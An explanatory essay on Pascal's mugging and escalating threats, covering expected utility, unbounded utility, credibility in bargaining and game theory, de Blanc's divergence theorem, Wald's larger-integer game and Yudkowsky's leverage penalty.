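# Escalating threats and expected utility: how to decide when a rival can always raise the stakes

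## What is the problem of escalating threats?

An escalating threat is a threat whose maker can raise the stake again after any reply. The stake is the size of the threatened harm or, if the speaker makes an offer instead, of the promised benefit. Such threats are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, under which an agent should weigh each possible outcome by its probability. If a speaker can raise the stake without limit and without giving anything up, even a claim that the agent finds barely credible can outweigh everything else she cares about. A second speaker can then outweigh the first by naming a bigger number. The puzzle in this form dates from the 2000s, but part of it was already studied in the 1950s, when economists working on bargaining asked how the power to hurt the other side changes a deal.

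### The mugger's arithmetic

The best-known case is a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so his threat fails and he offers instead to bring back double the money tomorrow, or ten times the money. Pascal grants that there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man keeps his word, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal still refuses, because he finds larger promises less believable. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts that the man has so much.

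The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. He gives one in 10 quadrillion to the further claim that the man has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair trade, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

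1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 Utils

Pascal stands to gain 99 Utils after subtracting the 1 Util in his wallet. He admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

The order of the questions matters because Pascal commits himself to a probability that covers every promise, however large, before the mugger chooses the number. With the 20,000 livres, Pascal had heard the number first and lowered his estimate to suit. The central question is whether he could have kept lowering it fast enough as the promises grew. Pascal also objects that he has come to distrust arguments about infinite value, such as his own Wager on the existence of God, but the mugger replies that his powers are finite.

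Bostrom took the puzzle's name from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In that version the stranger makes a threat. He demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very fast growth, one arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows, one fewer than in Yudkowsky's number, give a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, which has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

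The notation matters because it is short. Yudkowsky had in mind an ideal reasoner that gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Adding an arrow barely lengthens the description but enlarges the stake beyond comprehension. He notes that multiplying 3^^^^3 by a decimal fraction with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters, followed by a 1, still gives roughly 3^^^^3. Most people would dismiss the threat anyway, but he worried that a machine built to follow the calculation would have no such instinct to stop.

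### Expected utility

The rule that Pascal follows is to choose the act with the highest expected utility: the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. In symbols, for an act A and outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this, in its entry on expected utility, with a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. If she takes her umbrella she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it she gets 0 in the rain and 10 in the sun, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she takes it.

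A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, such as the walker's 60 per cent for rain or Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion for the mugger's promise. It measures the agent's confidence, so two people who have seen the same clouds may have different credences about rain.

Pascal also has an unbounded utility function, meaning that his measure of value lacks an upper limit, a lower limit, or both. For him, 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and doubling the number always doubles the value. A bounded function has both limits. For example, someone might value each further happy day a little less than the one before, so that no number of them adds up to more than 1,000 Utils. An offer like the one in the alley depends on a missing upper limit, while a threat depends on a missing lower one. Yudkowsky's stranger therefore needs a target for whom the billionth death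 is about as bad as the first.

Unbounded value is easy to confuse with infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), treats them as two distinct forms of one challenge to the theory. In Pascal's Wager, a single outcome, eternal life with God, has infinite utility, so any non-zero credence in it outweighs every finite consideration. If a utility function is unbounded but never infinite, every outcome has a finite value, but for any finite value, some outcome has a greater one. So whatever finite value Pascal places on his wallet, and whatever fixed non-zero credence he has announced, the mugger can promise a finite reward large enough to outweigh the loss of the wallet.

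### Threats, offers and warnings

Bostrom's mugger ends by making an offer and Yudkowsky's makes a threat, yet the calculations look alike because offers and threats have the same logical form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out, in both cases the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the hearer does some act. The two differ in how they compare with a baseline, which is roughly the situation the hearer would have been in anyway. A proposal is a threat if the option she likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. An armed robber threatens a passer-by because she will be hurt if she keeps her purse, and people who keep their purses normally aren't hurt. A salesman makes an offer because a customer who turns down his holiday package is no worse off than before he spoke. The same words can be either,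 depending on the baseline, so "your money or your life" is a threat from a man in an alley but might be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

The baseline can be harder to identify than this. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion shaped the later debate, imagined an owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him.

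Expected utility compares paying with refusing and uses no baseline. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on whether refusing leaves the target where she was, as with a promise, or makes her worse off, as with a threat. The difference does matter to the speaker. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of a 1960 book by the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, whereas a promise that succeeds must be kept. Someone who expects a threat to work can therefore enlarge it without expecting to carry it out. An honest promiser has to deliver more with every increase, though a liar can raise his promises as freely as his threats.

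A warning differs from a threat in that the speaker does not choose the harm. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, illustrates this with an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer warns his partner if he tells her he will accidentally tread on her foot unless she keeps time, but threatens her if he says he will do it on purpose. Someone who gives a warning can exaggerate the harm, but cannot respond to a refusal by making it bigger.

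The same article uses Schelling's distinction between deterrent threats, meant to keep someone from starting something, and compellent threats, meant to make someone do something. The demand for five dollars is compellent. Between states, the side making a compellent threat often has to inflict some harm and hold more in reserve, so that each blow signals that a worse one could follow. This escalation by deed uses resources at every step, unlike escalation by naming larger numbers.

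### When the other side reasons too

So far we have treated the mugger as a fact about the world that has some probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes decision theory, which treats outcomes as moves of nature, from game theory, which deals with outcomes that depend on the reasoning of other agents, who are also reasoning about one another.

The basic solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer together, worth 2 to each, or each catch a hare separately, worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets nothing. Both hunting deer is a Nash equilibrium. Both hunting hare is also one, since neither hunter gains by switching to deer alone.

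Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. The encyclopedia article *Subgame Perfection* gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market where another is already established. If the newcomer expects a fight, its best choice is to stay out, and the established firm then never has to fight, so "stay out" and "fight" form a Nash equilibrium. But if the newcomer did enter, fighting would not be the established firm's best reply. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out the equilibrium based on the threat to fight and leaves the one in which the newcomer enters and the established firm accommodates it.

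The established firm's threat fails because it is not credible. A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the other side defied it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives examples of threats that are credible and threats that are not. Someone who says he will cut his price if his competitor does is only stating what he would have an incentive to do. A driver who threatens to ram a car that will not yield has no incentive to do it, before the event or after.

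This use of "credible" differs from the everyday sense, "believable", which is the one the mugging cases need. One of Nozick's conditions for coercion is that the target finds the claim credible, but Pascal pays the mugger despite finding his claim about as unbelievable as a claim can be.

The last term, the disagreement point, comes from bargaining theory and means what each party gets if bargaining fails. If two people must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, the disagreement point is zero for both. If one of them can break the other's $50 window when the talks fail, it becomes zero for her and minus $50 for him. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. Because that theory measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, a threat can change the division without being carried out.

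### Three settings

Proposals for dealing with escalating threats tend to have a particular kind of case in view, and three kinds recur.

In the simplest cases, including both mugging stories, one claimant names a stake that the target cannot verify. The claimant can raise the stake with no effort. Bostrom's mugger multiplies his promise by 100 in a single sentence, and he does not have to deliver the magic until tomorrow. Pascal also has no way to inspect the Seventh Dimension. One early commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that once the number exceeds what the hearer can confirm or even imagine, its exact size stops mattering, and she faces either overwhelming force or a bluff. The basic calculation treats the claimant's behaviour as a chance event, so it assumes that he does not react to the target's policy. But in Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger has heard that Pascal is committed to maximising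 expected utility and values happy days, and he shapes his pitch accordingly.

The problem changes when two claimants want the target to do opposite things. Suppose a second stranger in the alley tells Pascal that he will lose 100,000 quadrillion happy days if he pays the mugger. If he finds her claim as likely as the mugger's, paying has an expected loss of 10,000 Utils against an expected gain of 100, so he should keep his wallet, at least until the mugger raises his offer. Both strangers can still name any number they like, and Pascal can check neither claim. But each now has to beat the other's last number as well as persuade Pascal.

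The opposing claim may also be a possibility that someone merely imagines, with no rival making bids or responding to them. Yudkowsky recalls the standard reply to Pascal's Wager, that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. A commenter on his post remarked that, for all anyone knows, typing QWERTYUIOP might cause a near-infinity of deaths somewhere.

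Finally, two parties may threaten each other, as a union and an employer do, or two nuclear powers. Carrying out such a threat usually hurts the party that made it. Because this harm comes only if the threat fails, Schelling held that, for deterrence, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. In his view, threatening atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would be superfluous but not exorbitant, so long as people took it seriously. Each party can also study the other's weapons, finances and interests to judge whether the other would have reason to carry out its threat. A party that lacks such a reason may therefore look for a way to bind itself in advance.

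Above all, both sides react to policy. Schelling observes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, so a target who arranges to be out of reach may never receive the threat. Whether anyone would enforce a threat depends in part on how often the parties meet. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find enforcement much less problematic when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's original model, where they meet once.

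## When does a larger threat outrun disbelief?

People usually find a claim less believable the bigger it gets. Whether this protects the target of a threat depends on how fast her belief falls compared with how fast the stake rises. Let n be the number the speaker names, u(n) the value at stake for her, and p(n) her credence, once she has heard n, that he will do as he says. (Strictly, p(n) is the difference her answer makes: the probability of the harm if she refuses, minus its probability if she pays.) Giving in is then worth p(n) · u(n) to her. The speaker can exploit her without limit if this product grows without limit as n rises:

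for every price c, there is some n such that p(n) · u(n) > c

The speaker picks n, so he needs only one value that makes the product large enough, even if the product doesn't rise steadily. The target can't protect herself by dividing her credence by a constant. If she decides she has been a trillion times too trusting, every product becomes a trillion times smaller, and the speaker names a larger n. If the product instead never exceeds some ceiling, he can't get more than that ceiling, whatever number he names. He could still get something by asking for less, or raise the ceiling with better evidence of his powers.

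Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, and he values n happy days n times as much. The table shows the expected value to him, in happy days, of a promise of n days, for four ways his credence in the promise might depend on n.

| Credence in a promise of n days | n = 1,000 | n = 10¹⁸ | n = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 / 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | 100 | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 / (1,000 × √n) | 0.03 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
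| 1 / (1,000 × n) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 / (1,000 × n²) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻³³ |

In Bostrom's story, Pascal keeps his credence fixed at the figure he announces, and the mugger wins the wallet by offering 10¹⁸ days. Any floor above zero on Pascal's credence has the same effect. So does a credence that falls with the square root of n, the number of days promised, because it falls more slowly than the promise grows. If his credence falls as 1/n, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Pascal then keeps his wallet because his expected gain stays at 0.001, which is less than the wallet's value of 1, but a more trusting man with a credence of 5/n would hand his over for any promise of ten days or more. If the credence falls as 1/n², every increase makes the offer worse, so the mugger does best with a modest one.

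Pascal's credence has to fall as fast as the value of the claim rises, whatever number the mugger uses to express it. Suppose Pascal's credence is 1 / (1,000 × n), where n is the number he hears. The mugger can then offer "two to the power of n days". At n = 40 that is about a trillion days, and the offer's expected value is about 27 million days.

### Short names for vast numbers

The same trick works against the ideal reasoner that worried Yudkowsky. Its prior, the credence it gives a hypothesis before any evidence, halves with every extra bit (binary digit) in the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. Yudkowsky remarks in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), that this penalty seems strict in everyday life, where 20 extra bits make a claim a million times less probable.

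The penalty is still far too small to offset Yudkowsky's up-arrows. Suppose each extra arrow lengthens the program by ten bits, which divides the credence by 1,024. Going from 3^3 to 3^^3 raises the stake from 27 to about 7.6 trillion, so the product of credence and stake becomes about 276 million times larger. The next arrow divides the credence by 1,024 again but raises the stake to a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes. Ten bits per arrow also overstates the penalty, because a program that takes the number of arrows as an input needs only about ten binary digits to specify a thousand of them.

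Most large numbers have no such short name. A typical number with 1,000 binary digits needs a program of roughly 1,000 bits to spell it out, so its prior is about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one over the number itself. For typical numbers, the prior falls about as 1/n, which would be fast enough to stop the mugger from gaining by raising the stake, but he will pick a number that has a short name.

The rest of the stranger's story also takes many bits to specify. Yudkowsky points out that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" needs far more bits than the English words suggest, since it involves a simulated world, an outside machine that can run vast computations, and a stranger in contact with whoever operates it. However, these extra bits are the same for every number he might name, so they only divide the credence by a constant. The standard measures of complexity count a program's length and ignore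 the time and memory it needs to run, which is why a vast universe can have a very short description.

### Pascal offers a formula

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite the dialogue so that Pascal refuses to state a floor on the odds. The mugger again asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make. Pascal won't answer until he has heard the promise, because whatever odds he gave in advance, the mugger could name a reward so extravagant that it would be less likely than those odds. The mugger assures him that he may lower his estimate later, since the content of the promise would be new information, but Pascal still refuses and keeps his wallet.

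The mugger then asks for a formula instead, one that gives the odds for each possible number of days. Pascal thinks the chance of getting even one day is about one in a billion, and proposes that the chance of getting x days, if the mugger promises x, is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Multiplying this probability by x always gives less than a millionth of a day. The product behaves like the 1/n row of the table, so no single promise of x days can be worth the wallet.

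But the mugger hasn't yet promised anything, and to value the deal as it stands Pascal must also guess what the promise will be. He supposes that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2ˣ. Adding up all the possibilities gives

Σ x / (2ˣ × 10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

which is two billionths of a happy day (the dialogue has one billionth). Pascal declines.

At this point the mugger's Boss steps into the alley. She has arranged that if the mugger was going to offer x days, 2ˣ others just like him will silently promise Pascal the same x days. If each of them is as likely to deliver as the mugger, every term in the sum has to be multiplied by 2ˣ, which cancels the 2ˣ underneath:

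Σ x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The terms now rise towards one millionth instead of shrinking to zero, so the sum diverges, or grows past every finite number. A little over a million terms add up to one happy day, the value of the wallet. Pascal protests that the story about the associates is crazy and gives it odds of one in 1,000 quadrillion. The mugger replies that the sum still diverges when divided by 1,000 quadrillion.

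The Boss's arrangement also works when the mugger states his promise outright. If he names 40 days, he has about a trillion associates and the total on offer is about 44 trillion days, which Pascal's formula values at about 42,000. Pascal's extra division by 1,000 quadrillion only raises the number of days the mugger must name from 40 to about 100. If he names x days, the credence still falls roughly as 1/x, but the total on offer now grows as x × 2ˣ.

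Pascal therefore changes the formula to 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)). Averaged over everything he might be promised, the deal is again worth a negligible fraction of a day, even counting the associates. The mugger concedes that the mathematics can be made to work, but he concedes too much, because he could name x himself. The 2ˣ associates would then make the offer worth almost exactly x/10⁶ days, which exceeds the value of the wallet once x passes a million and keeps growing after that. To be safe against a stated promise as well, Pascal would need a credence that falls at least as fast as 1 / (x × 2ˣ).

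The mugger instead asks why Pascal prefers the new formula to the one that satisfied him a few minutes ago. Pascal admits that he has no reason apart from wanting the sum to stay finite. He concludes that he faces a four-way dilemma:

- He can give odds that never fall below some floor, and then a large enough promise makes it rational to pay.
- He can give odds that fall at the same rate as the rewards rise, and then the Boss's additions make it rational to pay.
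- He can give odds that fall much faster, and change them whenever the mugger describes some new power, but this is ad hoc.
- He can refuse to give odds at all, but he has no independent reason for that either, and it makes him wonder whether he can give odds for anything.

Changing the formula is less arbitrary than the mugger claims. Pascal says he agreed to the original formula on the understanding that no other muggers were involved, so the Boss is new information, and people should revise their estimates when they learn that an offer differs from what they thought. This justifies some revision, but it doesn't determine which formula he should adopt or guarantee that its probabilities will fall fast enough. Hiller and Hasan's own solution doesn't address the formula and instead appeals to equally unlikely rewards for keeping the wallet.

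### The St Petersburg game

When the sum diverges, Pascal complains that he has seen this trick before, in St Petersburg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected winnings are

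½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, so a player who maximizes expected value should apparently pay any finite fee for one game. Pascal paid a million rubles to play and won four.

The Boss's offer has the same structure, with infinitely many small terms that don't shrink toward zero. No single prize in the St Petersburg game adds more than a dollar to its expected value, so it takes all of them together to justify a large fee. If the casino can pay no more than 2³⁰ dollars, just over a billion, the game is worth only $31. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, names one enormous number, and that single term is enough. Even if he could grant no more than 1,000 quadrillion days, paying him would still have the higher expected utility for Pascal.

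Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game. A casino offering that game has to supply a coin and show that it has some money. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game by arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. That reply doesn't work on the mugger, who doesn't have to show anything because Pascal has already allowed for the chance that he is lying. Extra money is also worth less to people the more they have, whereas Pascal values every happy day equally. The mugger doesn't need a casino or an alley to make his offer. He suggests to the reader that anyone can imagine he is secretly the next person they will talk to, with an unspoken offer from himself and his Boss.

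Pascal is better off with the mugger than with the coin game in one respect, because he can reconsider how much he believes the mugger but can't change the odds of a fair coin. He would still have to decide how to evaluate the coin game, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many have concluded that unbounded utility is irrational, while others keep it and rank such gambles without assigning them numerical expected values.

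### De Blanc's theorem

Pascal's sum diverged because the Boss interfered, but de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that, for a large class of agents, the sum diverges before anyone makes an offer. His agent interacts with an unknown environment in steps. At each step she acts and then receives a perception. The environment is a rule that determines this perception from her actions so far. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and perceptions, and she wants to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

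The theorem rests on three assumptions. One is that she gives some positive credence to every environment that a computer program could generate, and never less than a minimum that a program could calculate from the environment's description. A prior that gives the i-th program in a list a weight of 1/2ⁱ would qualify. Another is that her utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions she receives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable step in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves.

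Finally, her utility is "computably unbounded". It has no upper limit, and for any number, however large, a program can find an opening stretch of perceptions that guarantees her at least that much utility, whatever she perceives afterwards.

The proof uses a function that grows too fast for any program to calculate. Given a list of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. For any function f that a program can calculate, some program in the list can calculate its own position, m, and print a number larger than f(m), so B(m) is larger than f(m). De Blanc uses this argument to show that B exceeds every such f at infinitely many values of n.

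He then turns each record-setting program into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and afterwards supplies perceptions worth at least as much as the number the program prints. Describing each environment takes only the program and a fixed recipe, so the agent's credence in it can't shrink faster than some calculable rate. The utilities grow as fast as B, which overtakes that rate infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least 1 to the agent's expected utility, so the sum does not converge to a finite number.

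If a decision-maker's utility is computably unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If her utility is computably unbounded below, as it must be for a threat with no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If both are true, every policy's expected utility is undefined, because it cannot be both plus and minus infinity.

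A harsher prior doesn't solve the problem. The agent could give the i-th program a weight of 1/2 to the power of 2ⁱ instead of 1/2ⁱ, but a program can calculate that penalty too, so B still overtakes it. Her observations also never lower her credence in the troublesome environments, because those environments agree with everything she has observed.

De Blanc concludes that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies, so it does not follow that she pays the mugger. Her situation differs from Pascal's, whose calculation gave him an answer, though one he disliked. The environments in the proof give her the same perceptions whatever she does, so the expected utilities of paying and refusing are both undefined.

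The theorem also doesn't cover every agent with unbounded utility. Suppose someone considers only how many happy days she will have, and gives n days a probability proportional to 1/n³. Her utility has no upper limit, but she expects about 1.37 days. The theorem doesn't apply to her because she considers far fewer possibilities than de Blanc's agent, and he lists a smaller set of hypotheses among the ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Another is a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if the value of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility, because the prior gives the most valuable sequences the lowest probabilities. If utility depends on something other than perceptions, the result depends on what that is.

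De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees a finite expected utility. For computable utility functions, this may also be the only remedy that doesn't change the agent's hypotheses. In an earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he studied a simpler agent who chooses a single input to an unknown function and cares about the output. Under similar assumptions about her beliefs, a computable utility function gives her finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

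### Naming the larger integer

Bounding utility does not remove every difficulty, because there may be no best choice even when very little is at stake. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Higher than the most high* describes a game in which Omega, the all-powerful being in many decision puzzles, asks you and Mrs X to each name an integer in private. Whoever names the higher integer gets 1 unit of utility, and the other gets nothing. Omega compensates you for any utility you lose while deciding, so you can take as long as you like. But a player who never answers loses to one who does, so you eventually have to name a number.

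If a tie is worth half a unit to each player, as one reader of the post assumed, then naming n + 1 instead of n never hurts you, and it helps if Mrs X has named n or n + 1. This is true of every n, so no number is a best choice. No pair of numbers would satisfy both players either, because at least one of them didn't win outright and could have won by naming a higher number.

In many games without a stable pair of choices, players can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random, but that fails here too. Suppose Mrs X draws her number from some lottery over the integers. The probabilities add up to one, so there is some N that she exceeds less than once in a million draws. If you name N + 1, you win at least 999,999 times in a million. The same argument works for one in a billion, or any other fraction, and it works equally for Mrs X, so in an equilibrium each of you would have to win with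 certainty, which is impossible.

Armstrong notes that picking your number by a lottery with an infinite expected value doesn't help, because you still have to beat Mrs X. If you use the St Petersburg lottery, she can name 1,000 and beat you 511 times out of 512.

Game theorists know a version of this game, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the loser pays the winner 1. Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, call it the best-known example of a game with countably infinite moves and no equilibrium. Games with finitely many players and moves always have an equilibrium if players may randomise.

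Whether Wald's game has an equilibrium depends on what counts as a random choice. In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) allow "finitely additive" strategies, whose probabilities need to add up only over finite collections of outcomes. A player can then give every integer a probability of zero and still be certain to name some integer, which will almost surely exceed any number fixed in advance. They prove that with such strategies, every game with bounded utilities has an equilibrium, including Wald's.

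This doesn't much help anyone who has to write down a number. A player who flips coins until some rule produces an integer is using an ordinary lottery, so the earlier argument applies to her. The new equilibria don't determine who wins either. In Wald's game, the payoff to one player can be anything from −1 to 1. If it has to be the limit of payoffs in games with finitely many numbers, it can only be a win, a loss or a draw. Khan and colleagues interpret these outcomes as one player being better at naming large integers or both being equally good. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (Capraro, 2011) obtains a fair game, with value zero, but only after adding a condition that treats the two players symmetrically.

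Armstrong's players answer in private because a player who heard Mrs X's number before choosing could add one to it and win. In *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?*, Aaronson tells an old joke about two noblemen who play by taking turns. The first thinks for hours before announcing "Eighty-three!", and the second, much impressed, concedes. Aaronson observes that the contest is pointless when played this way.

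The warier Pascal sees that the mugger gains an advantage by asking for his odds in advance, because the mugger can then name a number large enough to outweigh them. If the mugger has to name his number first, Pascal can always find a fraction small enough to offset it. But Pascal's credence is supposed to be how likely he thinks the promise is, so he can't choose one merely because it lets him refuse.

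## Can lower probabilities for larger claims stop it?

Pascal is safe from ever larger promises if his credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, but so far his only reason for lowering it that quickly has been to keep his wallet. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason. Hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of n other people, so each person's prior probability of being in that position should be inversely proportional to n. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

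### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky makes the idea more precise by assuming that at most ten major decisions settle any one person's fate, and that at most ten people are responsible for each decision. Each person then depends on at most 100 deciders, so a population of M people contains at most 100 × M pairs of a decider and a dependant. Anyone who decides the fate of n people is the decider in n of those pairs, so at most 100 × M / n people can have that much influence. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/n chance of being one of them.

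Unlike the complexity penalty, this penalty depends on how many people are at stake, so the mugger no longer benefits from choosing a vast number with a short name. If the target's credence in a promise to save n people is at most 100/n, the promise is worth at most 100 lives to her in expectation, however large n is.

Five dollars would still be a good price for saving a hundred lives, or even one. Yudkowsky imagines a target who gives a credence of 1/3^^^3 to a promise to save 3^^^3 people. She therefore expects to save one life, and haggles the mugger down to a penny for saving a 500th as many people. Her total expectation is also not finite, because each number of people she might save contributes one expected life, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum. *Evaluating the Infinite* describes a way to give such sums precise infinite values, under which a chance p of playing the St Petersburg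 game is worth p times as much as the game itself. But any positive fraction of an infinite value is also infinite, so extra doubt about the whole story would not make the value finite.

Yudkowsky proposes applying both penalties. If the mugger's story takes k bits to describe, the promise is worth at most about 100/2ᵏ lives, which is negligible for any story as elaborate as his. He also expects the sum over all such stories to converge.

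Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal alone, so lowering the probability according to the number of people affected does not help. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes and effects instead. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, very few days can settle what happens on all the others, so Pascal should think it very unlikely that today is one of them. This requires him to reason as if today were a random draw from all the days he might live, which is hard to justify because he knows the date.

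Another difficulty is that a bystander who overhears the offer can't save anyone herself, so the penalty gives her no direct reason to doubt the mugger, even though she has seen everything the target has seen. The two would then have very different credences based on the same evidence, unless being near such an event is just as improbable as being its target.

### Evidence that could never be enough

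The penalty can also be so large that even dramatic evidence doesn't overcome it. In the dialogue that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. The target puts the chance that she could affect so many people at about one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal an image of himself seated at a keyboard, and people in the next street scream. The target accepts that he may well come from outside the simulation, but she still won't believe that her five dollars would save that many people.

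Evidence can usually overcome a very small prior. Anyone who watches 100 coin flips ends up believing in a sequence that had a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ beforehand. But overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more than a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could not favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one, which he intends as an absurdly generous limit. Long before the evidence became that strong, a more likely explanation would be that the observer's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination.

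His second example replaces the mugger with a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. Her colleague works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation. He rejects the equations because they would give us so much leverage. This example is more damaging because most of us would willingly disbelieve a man in an alley, whatever he did to the sky, but nobody wants to reject a well-tested theory because of how many people it would allow to exist.

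### Paying without believing

Ordinary evidence is enough to overcome the leverage penalty when the stakes are as large as the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. The penalty gives this scenario a prior of about one in 10⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Our eyes deliver about a million bits a second, so looking around a room on Earth would be enough if such experiences are as rare elsewhere as they seem. People can therefore accept the penalty and still believe that they are unusually influential, if their evidence is equally unusual.

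If the mugger claims that a googolplex or 3^^^3 lives are at stake, no experience is rare enough to convince the target, but she might pay anyway. Suppose she thought the chance of seeing the sky split open was less than one in a billion. The sight is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying, so her credence rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10⁹/3^^^3. Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, that gives an expected billion lives, so she hands over five dollars while still certain that he is lying.

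She would pay the same amount if he had promised to save 3^^^^3 people, because the number of people cancels out. Only stronger evidence can increase the amount, and a trick that many impostors can perform is not evidence that he is honest. This seems a sensible way to behave, but it doesn't change her beliefs, so the physicist's colleague would still have to call the equations false. Yudkowsky also found the reasoning suspiciously clever and was uneasy about someone who pays after seeing the sky split but still gives the claim such low odds.

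He himself prefers to question the prior. Someone who gave a claim odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, and then met strong evidence for it, should suspect that she had misjudged the odds. The mugger can reply that if a split sky would persuade her, then by Bayes' rule her present credence can't be much lower than one divided by the strength of that evidence. That puts it above 1 in 10^(10²⁶), which is high enough for the mugger's argument to work when the stake is 3^^^3 lives.

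Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent but blames limited computing power. He compares it to mathematics, where someone might give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true, then 90 per cent after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious, because she had not worked out what followed from her axioms. Similarly, he says, the mugger has to produce the evidence, because imagining it doesn't show the person being threatened where her reasoning went wrong. This is a fair description of how people with finite minds behave, but it means that their protection comes from refusing to apply Bayes' rule to evidence they can easily imagine, rather than from the prior alone.

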